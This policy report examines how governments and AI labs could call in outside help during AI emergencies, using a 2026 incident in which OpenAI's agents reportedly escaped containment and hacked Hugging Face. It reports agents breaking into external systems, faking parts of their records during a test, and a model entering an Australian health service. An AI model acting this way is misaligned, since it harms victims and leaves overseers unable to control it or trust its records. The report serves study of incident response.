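There is no public sign that the FBI helped identify the intruder in July. OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Reuters' sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*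 (2026), but by then OpenAI believed it had shut down the models mainly responsible.

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the civilian agency most likely to understand a faulty model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. To study the July break-in, METR's three investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits, equal to about 4% of the agency's annual budget.

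Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that politicians could now soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope CAISI will gain influence and money. In an emergency, the arrangement could speed up a decision from the president's staff, but it could also make a lab more cautious about what it shows CAISI's engineers.

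### The June order and the October task force

On June 2, 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on the most capable models. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which labs give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability.

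Officials who had already tested a model would have a head start in an emergency. But most of the agents in July's attack ran on an unreleased research model, and a lab may run such a model internally long before planning to share it with anyone. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

Two other parts of the order could help victims. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Such a body could have warned other users of Artifactory about the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. The order also directs CISA to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Few of these organizations could run a large open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did. But the order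 doesn't require anyone to report an AI incident or specify who would respond to one.

In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it covers internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

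On October 4, Trump followed this with a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The group will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

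The task force could become useful just by deciding which agency labs should call in an emergency. But some labs would hesitate to call because its members include the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving customers, and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies.

### What labs must report, and how fast

States and foreign governments have set the main deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU deadlines below come from a voluntary code, and the Chinese ones come from general cybersecurity rules.

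| Who must hear | What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| Police or another suitable authority | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York state authorities | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
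| EU AI Office | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU AI Office | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Office | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Chinese authorities | A larger cybersecurity incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies |

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Its 24-hour reporting rule gives limited early warning because it applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. Stolen weights don't qualify until someone gets hurt or suffers a comparable loss, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). A lab could therefore discover the theft of its best model and not have to report it to California while there was still time to stop the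 thief.

Even without confirmed harm, a lab must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their records in July during a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

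According to Gomez and colleagues, the law also has no provision for counting smaller incidents together. OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and each incident could fall below the threshold even if they all had the same cause. EU rules already require banks to count related computer failures together.

Gomez and colleagues propose that a few events should trigger an alert before anyone is hurt: an AI's help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Alerting this early would produce more false alarms, but it would give helpers a chance to arrive before the damage is done.

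California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes and runs a mutual aid system for them. The office has experience finding fire engines in other counties, but SB 53 doesn't give it engineers who can examine a model, or the power to order a lab to accept them.

### Europe's AI Office

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. The code of practice, which labs can follow to show compliance, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the lab. Zhang and colleagues note that under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. After the first report, a lab sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report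 within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a lab to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A lab that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

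The Commission's experts might well find a fault the lab had missed. But they work for the body that decides on any fine, and their task is to check compliance or investigate a risk. The AI Office has no standing team a lab can call to stop a runaway model.

A lab would do better to call a national cyber team for practical help. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies in certain sectors must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. The team should reply within 24 hours of the warning if possible, and must offer advice and technical support if the company asks. The act of reporting must not increase the company's liability. This is the clearest case of a government giving something in return for a report, although a lab qualifies only if it works in a listed sector, such as cloud services. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has similar limits.

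### Britain's testers and responders

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests the most capable models. ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year. Its staff probably know more about how these models fail than any other government team in Europe, so they could help a lab diagnose a fault or check a repair.

The institute, which is not an emergency service, has no legal power to demand a model and depends on labs agreeing to give it access. A lab can therefore refuse its help without breaking any law, although it may lose some goodwill.

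The National Cyber Security Centre has far more practice with live incidents. It helped with 429 in the year to August 2025 and rated 204 as nationally significant. The centre belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so a lab might doubt it for the same reasons Google had to doubt the NSA. An AI emergency would probably need both bodies, one to secure the network and the other to study the model.

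### China's four phases

China has the most detailed official framework for AI emergencies of the four. It has built up a general system for disasters since the early 2000s, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** plans, training and supplies.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** watching for danger and raising the alarm.
3. **Response and rescue:** stopping the harm and helping victims.
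4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** repairing the damage and learning from it.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 added "artificial intelligence security" to a list of dangers for the whole country to monitor and prevent. Zhang and colleagues point out that earthquakes and infectious diseases are on the same list. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that the country should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

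In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, applied the four phases to companies that offer generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, such as cyberattacks and model tampering. They recommend that companies automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs, respond quickly to incidents, and review their response afterward.

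These guidelines tell companies how to prepare, but they are not binding. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, with less attention to catastrophes. Listing AI alongside earthquakes also doesn't create a team that can respond to AI incidents. China has soldiers and firefighters who train for earthquakes, but the people who could diagnose faulty models mostly work for the companies that build them.

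A Chinese lab would find it very hard to refuse official help. In an emergency the government can take over the use of private property, which it must then return or compensate for. The lab also depends on the Cyberspace Administration to stay in business, because the agency reviews AI services before companies can offer them to the public. The same agency oversees CNCERT, the technical centre that would help the lab with a cyber incident.

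### How OpenAI plans to involve outsiders

The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet the Californian and European rules. It has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cyberattacks. Under the first, OpenAI's own teams find the cause, contain the incident and work out how far it has spread. They then check whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable".

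OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks or judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't mention asking them to help during an incident. The plan for contacting the authorities covers reporting but has no procedure for requesting a government's engineers or legal powers.

OpenAI was more open in July than this plan suggests. It brought in CrowdStrike during the response, got help from JFrog and invited METR to investigate. The full response plans are not public and may cover outsiders in more detail. But an official reading the public framework could not tell when to expect a call or what the company would want.

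In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged Congress to ask which of OpenAI's rules determine when staff must notify the company's leaders, the victims and the government, and whether staff followed those rules in July. The framework answers the first question only in outline. Even a strict rule might not have helped in May and June, when staff didn't understand what they had found.

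### Why keep the helper and the regulator apart?

Hugging Face reported an unknown hacker to the police, and the hacker turned out to be OpenAI's agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, although Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Withdrawing it would not necessarily end the matter, because American prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring a case.

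A lab whose own model had escaped would take a bigger risk by calling the FBI. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if the break-in was accidental, but most lawyers would still want to review the facts before letting engineers talk freely to federal agents, which takes time.

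California has since sued OpenAI, and the EU may investigate it. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a Republican-led Senate inquiry. An executive who watched this could reasonably decide to tell officials only what the law requires.

American aviation dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the government moved the reporting system to NASA. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who files one promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA has since received more than two million reports. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a serious AI incident is more like an accident than a near miss.

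Britain has tried the same approach with live cyberattacks. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator agreed that the centre would pass on what a victim told it only with the victim's consent. The regulator also said it would look for ways to reduce penalties for companies that work with the centre. An AI lab could therefore speak fairly freely to Britain's responders, but it would still have to file its own report with the regulator.

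US law provides part of this protection. A 2022 law on cyber incidents generally bars governments from punishing a company using information they learned only from its required report to CISA. They can still act on the same facts if they learn them from another source. That limit seems fair, since a careless lab shouldn't be able to prevent evidence from being used against it by showing it to a helper first.

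California's AI law is weaker on this point. Labs report to the emergency office, not the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the office may pass the reports to other state agencies, so a lab has little assurance about who will eventually read them.

### Why put one authority in command?

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is good evidence for the opposite view. In March 1979 one of the plant's reactors partly melted. For two days officials gave conflicting accounts, and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading. President Carter then sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the commission, to lead the federal effort at the site and speak for the government, and the confusion eased. The commission later fined the plant's operator $155,000, even though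 it had helped the company during the accident.

A single commander can also settle conflicts that separate agencies would argue about, such as whether to wipe a machine or keep it as evidence. A cloud company may receive one order to shut down a data centre and another to keep its hospital customers' records online.

Experts are also scarce, so if CAISI had to supply one team to help labs and another to investigate them, it would probably do both badly.

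Three Mile Island's operator could not realistically keep the regulator away, because it needed a federal licence to run the plant and radiation detectors outside would have exposed a serious leak. An American AI lab needs no such licence, and nobody outside may notice that it has lost control of a model. The case for a helper that doesn't punish is stronger when a lab can more easily hide an incident.

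A government can separate punishment from help and still put one agency in command. That agency would direct the response and share the information other victims need to protect themselves, while a different agency would investigate later using its own legal powers. In the United States, CISA and the FBI already divide the work on cyberattacks roughly this way, but no one has decided which of them would direct CAISI's engineers in an AI incident, or who could overrule all three.

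### Powers that exist mostly on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government create an AI emergency unit, hold regular drills and set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also recommended basing inspectors inside labs, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants, and dividing work between agencies more clearly. In one of its scenarios, employees worry that their company's new model threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. The task force could still take on this work, though Trump's announcement didn't give it an emergency role.

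The president has some drastic powers that were not designed for AI. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take control of communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. It is unclear whether this covers a data centre, or whether a runaway model would count as a threat of war. A president who seized a lab without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without such authority, even to keep them running during the Korean War.

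Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is broader. Ministers can respond to a threat of serious damage to human welfare by making emergency regulations, which can allow the government to take property. The regulations lapse after 30 days. They could cover a lab's offices and servers in Britain, including Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but not a data centre in Texas. The government didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

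The EU's power to withdraw a model is more specific and is already in force, but the Commission has yet to use it in an emergency. The US government has used its export controls, blocking the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Both powers can stop a lab from supplying a model to others, but neither would have shut down the agents inside OpenAI's network in July or could stop a thief who was already running a stolen copy.

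## Would one country ask another for help with an AI emergency?

Allies probably would ask each other for help, while rivals are more likely to exchange warnings and then deal with the problem separately. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither promised to send the other help. In 1986, governments wrote a treaty on emergency assistance for nuclear accidents. Much of it would work for AI, but its rules on secrets require more trust than rivals have in each other.

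### The US–China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports. The two countries had a deal five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

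ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. In a fact sheet of September 25, the White House said the countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" the next day. Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council expected it "in November 2026".

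The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, which might not have included the Hugging Face break-in. The governments also haven't said who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They haven't published a response time either, so a warning sent on a Saturday might not be answered until Monday.

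Who staffs the channel will affect how useful it is. In earlier AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This time, Bessent has led the American side. The Treasury can negotiate a deal, but it presumably has few people who could interpret a report about a malfunctioning model at short notice.

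The November talks didn't settle these questions in public. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met there on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third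 Summit* (2026).

These three post-meeting reports do not mention the alert channel, so it is unclear whether anyone could use it yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why a warning is not a promise of help

A government that receives a warning can protect its own networks and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees a danger of such mistakes when AI is involved in hacking. The announced channel does not, however, oblige either country to send engineers, lend computing power or shut down a server. Officials could use it to ask for this help, but they would have to negotiate the terms during the emergency.

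Even sending a warning can be risky. A useful warning may have to describe the software flaw that a model is exploiting, and the other country's spies could use that flaw before everyone has fixed it. If thieves have copied a model's weights, warning a rival reveals that a stolen copy exists. Each government will therefore be tempted to leave out the details the other most needs.

A government also can't share information it doesn't have. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, so even with a good channel to Beijing, American officials would have had no warning from the company to pass on before then.

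### The record of the hotlines

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had proposed an incident channel before the September deal. In that proposal, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe how the two countries' existing emergency lines have worked in practice:

| Crisis | What happened to the emergency lines |
|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
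| Collision of American and Chinese military planes near Hainan, 2001 | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China left the military telephone link dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the military link dormant |

China seems to have treated answering the phone as a concession and withheld it when angry, which was more of a problem in these cases than the equipment. Setting up a call on the military link also takes 48 hours' notice, about as long as OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems.

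All four crises were political confrontations, so they are an imperfect guide to how countries would respond to an accident. China might well answer a call about a runaway model that threatened Chinese hospitals. But an AI accident could also happen during a dispute over Taiwan, and Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to answer.

### What IAPS proposed

Elmgren and Koh designed their channel to give both governments as little reason as possible to refuse it. It would be voluntary, create no enforceable duties and give neither side an advantage. It would carry only factual, technical information, and officials would not use it to assign blame, swap intelligence or argue about AI policy. China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the strongest safeguard against this is for both governments to be roughly equally worried about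 the risks, because neither would then want to delay a channel it expected to benefit from.

One proposal would put civilian agencies in charge of an emergency line between the United States and China, since governments often cut military contacts first in a political dispute. The State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could work with its internet regulator. Staff would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that they knew each other and noticed if the line stopped working.

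Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. It would probably also leave out July's break-in, which was urgent but didn't need a large-scale response. The scale requirement would keep the channel from filling with minor alerts, but it could delay a warning until an incident had grown. The channel would not handle attacks that one side clearly blamed on the other's government.

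A later IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, went further. It calls for a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, write procedures for alerts, and review incidents together afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee specialist groups that include people from industry, which matters because the companies would have most of the facts. The reviews could be particularly useful, since each side would learn how the other had interpreted its messages.

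Godek and Elmgren base their design partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They take it as evidence that such talks can last if they are held regularly and narrow in scope. But China cancelled the talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. A standing dialogue could probably survive a period of bad relations and still be unavailable when an emergency happens.

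The later proposal would give the two countries a shared vocabulary and people who know whom to call. It still does not provide for sending help, although Elmgren and Koh wanted their channel to allow closer coordination later.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear assistance

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. Yet its diplomats soon asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out a reactor fire. The government was willing to ask for advice, even though it would not have welcomed foreign teams at the plant.

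That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear organisation, adopted two treaties. One requires countries to warn others about an accident whose radiation could cross a border. The other, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, covers emergency help. The US–China channel resembles the first treaty but doesn't legally require either country to give a warning. There is nothing like the second treaty for AI.

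A country can ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident started elsewhere. It must say what help it needs and, where practicable, give the other country enough information to judge whether it can provide that help. That country must answer promptly but may refuse. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

The requesting country directs the overall effort on its own territory. The helper names someone to stay in immediate charge of its own staff and equipment, so foreign specialists can keep their own safety rules without setting up a rival command.

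**Confidentiality.** Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn and use it only for the agreed assistance. The helper must make every effort to coordinate with the requester before telling the public about its work.

A helper can work for free or ask to be repaid for its costs. In deciding, it should consider factors such as the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. Even after asking, it can waive or postpone repayment.

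The requesting country cannot arrest or prosecute the helper's staff for what they do as part of their duties, and its courts cannot hear civil cases against them over that work. The country also cannot seize the helper's equipment.

Under the treaty, the requester agrees not to sue over death, injury or damage that the helper causes on the requester's territory while assisting. If someone else sues, the requester handles the claim and pays. It also compensates the helper for injured staff and lost equipment. Unlike American oil-spill law, the treaty protects even a grossly careless helper, with an exception only for wilful misconduct.

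These last two sets of terms are strong as written, but a country can opt out of them when it joins, or refuse to cover gross negligence, and several have done so. A helper therefore has to check which terms the country it is flying to has accepted. Either side can also ask to end the assistance at any time, after consulting the other.

More than 120 countries have joined the convention, including the United States and China. Both have therefore accepted, at least for radiation emergencies, that a foreign government's experts might work on their territory under agreed rules.

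### Goiânia

In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal removed part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a city in central Brazil. The part contained highly radioactive caesium-137 powder. They sold it to a scrap dealer, who noticed that the powder glowed blue and gave some to friends and relatives. A visiting physicist identified the radiation on September 29, sixteen days after the theft.

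Brazil asked the IAEA for help under the new convention, which it had signed but did not ratify until 1990. Doctors and radiation specialists came from several countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Argentina. Brazil's nuclear energy commission stayed in charge. The commission and its partners examined about 112,000 people, found 249 of them contaminated, and cleared radioactive waste from homes and streets.

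Four people died. It is hard to say how many lives the foreign specialists saved, because they advised Brazilian teams that were already treating the same patients. For example, eight patients received an experimental drug to restore their white blood cells, and four of them died, but there was no untreated group to compare them with.

Goiânia is better evidence that the legal terms can work. Brazil asked for foreign experts within days of discovering the accident and kept control of the response, even though the treaty did not yet bind it. But this was an easy case politically, because the experts needed to see hospital patients and a scrapyard and had no reason to go near Brazil's uranium enrichment plant. The plant was sensitive because enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or bombs, and Brazil's president had revealed earlier that month that the country had secretly learned to do it.

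### What would carry over to AI

| | Goiânia, 1987 | A runaway AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Brazilian authorities | A private lab, possibly in another country |
| What helpers need to see | Patients, homes and scrapyards | Logs, and perhaps training methods or weights |
| What a dishonest helper could take | Very little of strategic value | A working copy of the model |
| Could it look like an attack? | Hardly | Yes, if the model breaks into foreign systems |
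| How responders know it is over | Radiation meters | Possibly no reliable test |

The terms on requests, costs, immunities and claims would need little change. A foreign engineer who wipes the wrong server faces much the same legal problem as a foreign doctor who gives the wrong drug. A country could also ask for assistance with an accident that began elsewhere, which would help because an American model might do its worst damage in Europe or Asia.

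Direction of the help would be harder to arrange, because the 1986 convention binds countries and AI labs are companies. The American government could agree to accept British experts, but to let them into OpenAI it would still need the company's consent or legal powers it may not have. An AI agreement would have to include the labs, most simply through contracts signed in advance.

Confidentiality is the weakest part of this approach when applied to AI. Partners who trust each other can rely on a promise to use information only for the emergency, but nobody can check whether a rival has kept that promise or deleted its copy of a model's weights. If the model runs inside a military network, a foreign team might also learn how that network is defended. The Russian navy restricted Norwegian divers to the stern of the Kursk, and armed forces would probably give foreign AI experts even less access.

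But foreign teams don't always need access. The requester could send a cleaned-up description of the fault and ask whether anyone had seen it before, much as the Soviets asked about the reactor fire. Or it could ask the other country to act at home by closing accounts, blocking addresses or shutting down servers that run a stolen copy. China did something similar in 2009, when it quickly agreed to help block the addresses that the Conficker worm was using. Neither requires sending anyone across a border, so rivals seem much more likely to agree to these kinds of help than to a visiting team.

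Computing power is a less promising form of help. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne). An American government would struggle to justify lending China these chips during an emergency, because it could not easily tell how China was using them.

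### When an accident looks like an attack

Suppose agents in an American lab escape and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators would see stolen passwords and traffic from American servers, just as they would if the US government had ordered the attack. In July, two American companies on friendly terms needed a week to work out whose agents were responsible. Rival governments might not wait that long before retaliating.

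A quick American warning that the incident was an accident could help, but a real attacker would say the same. The lab could make the warning more believable by including facts that China can check, such as which accounts the agents are using and when it will shut them down. If the traffic stops on schedule, an accident becomes more likely, though an attacker could stage that too. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, which leaves room for mistakes even when a warning is true (EconoTimes).

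An offer of help can look suspicious as well. If Chinese engineers offered to examine the American lab's servers, American officials would have to consider whether the engineers wanted to spy, and even whether China had caused the incident to get them access. Chinese officials would have to consider the same possibilities if Americans offered to help. A country may therefore be least willing to admit staff from the government with the most relevant experience.

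### Should governments draft agreements before a crisis?

Chatham House thinks governments should draft agreements before an AI crisis. A crisis can make leaders willing to sign agreements they previously refused, but it leaves officials little time to write them.

The nuclear treaties support this argument. After the Chernobyl accident, experts drafted them in about four weeks that summer, and governments adopted them only five months after the accident. The experts worked this fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984. Few governments had shown much interest in turning those guidelines into a treaty before Chernobyl, but the text was ready when they changed their minds.

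Five months is still far too long for the emergency that prompts the talks. Ready-made drafts would mostly help with the next emergency, unless governments could put a short agreement into effect within days. The response at Goiânia suggests they could, since Brazil and its helpers worked from terms that Brazil had not ratified.

Sceptics doubt that a lack of written agreements is the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that governments need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Without such agencies, backing from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". This objection applies in the United States, where no agency is in charge of AI emergencies.

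The American government also distrusts anything that looks like international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks with China but has written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Critics could portray an agreement on assistance as the first step towards regulation, even though it need not regulate anyone and the 1986 convention lets a country refuse any request.

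A draft might also not fit the emergency that actually happens. One written in 2024 might have covered a model that helped a terrorist, but not 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Lists of triggers will go out of date quickly. Terms on visas, payment, lawsuits and who gives orders should last much longer, because they don't depend on what the model has done. These terms also take lawyers the longest to negotiate, so they are the best place to start.

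Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States and China begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even those (EconoTimes). The two countries probably can't reach an agreement to send teams now, but allies could sign one much sooner.

### What allies could do

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. In 2025 they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

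The network has no emergency role, but its members could take on some useful tasks without much new law. If one institute found a dangerous fault in a model, the others could check the models available to them for the same fault that day. They could also review each other's diagnoses, and staff who had already tested models together would spend less time arguing about methods. A round-the-clock contact list would cost almost nothing.

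The network's members could do little to contain an incident. Most have no power to order a lab to stop a model or hand over its weights, and some have small staffs. China is not a member. Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States, so it might be able to pass technical questions between them, much as the IAEA can pass on a request for nuclear help.

Police forces already have an emergency network for cybercrime. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most of its allies have joined, requires each member to keep a contact available at all hours. These contacts can give technical advice and arrange for another country to preserve data, which could help if an AI system had left traces on foreign servers. But the network exists for criminal cases, and an AI system's accidental escape may not be a crime. China and Russia also have not joined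 the convention.

A country that asks for help can also fail to use what its allies send. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, American aircraft mapped the fallout, and the United States gave Japan the results within days. Two Japanese agencies did not pass the maps on to the prime minister's office, and some residents fled in the direction the radiation had spread. Neither the two countries' close alliance nor their membership in the 1986 convention ensured that the maps reached the people deciding whom to evacuate.

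An ally may need help from the AI lab more than from another government's experts. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered private parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If Australian staff had noticed an unknown intruder, their own cyber responders could have blocked it, and Britain or Japan could have lent them more people. None of them could have switched the model off or read its reasoning. To get that help, Australia would have had to find out that the intruder was OpenAI's model and then ask the company, or ask Washington to press it.

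## What would a working arrangement for calling in help contain?

A working arrangement would settle ten terms before an emergency: what triggers a call, who may make it, who the helpers are, how much they may see, who commands them, what they must keep secret, who is liable for their mistakes, who pays, who may publish what, and how the help ends. Published proposals for AI mainly cover the trigger and the choice of helpers. American states have settled most of the other terms for natural disasters, including liability and payment.

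### What the published proposals cover

In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, gathered 36 experts from 12 countries in London to discuss serious AI incidents. Its account of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, reports that response capacity "exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans that nobody has tested, and some staff trained so long ago that they no longer remember what to do. The Future Society recommends named leaders, regular drills and emergency powers with explicit thresholds for their use, but leaves governments to set the thresholds. The recommendations had notable support at the session but were not a consensus.

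A draft plan for the first 72 hours of an incident, published to invite criticism, gives a more specific order of work. In the first hours the lab secures its logs, records which model versions were involved, and separates what staff saw from what they think it means. It then writes a preliminary report that ranks the possible explanations and notes missing evidence and disagreements. Outside experts check the lab's reasoning, but accountable officials make decisions such as whether to shut off a model or warn a foreign government. By the third day the public needs some explanation, because staff, users and journalists will already be guessing.

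This plan would make it harder for a lab's first theory of what went wrong to become the official account. It would be less help to a lab that needs more engineers that night.

Zhang and colleagues suggest in one sentence that a lab might call on experts vetted in advance, from government or independent organisations, to help patch a model or give advice. The most detailed plan for vetting these experts is in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, but it would bring them into the US government rather than into a lab.

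| Proposal | What it would settle | What a lab would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues' eight-criterion test | When an incident needs an international response | Helpers, and terms for using them |
| The 72-hour plan | The order of work, and who judges and who decides | A quick way to call people in, and terms on liability and payment |
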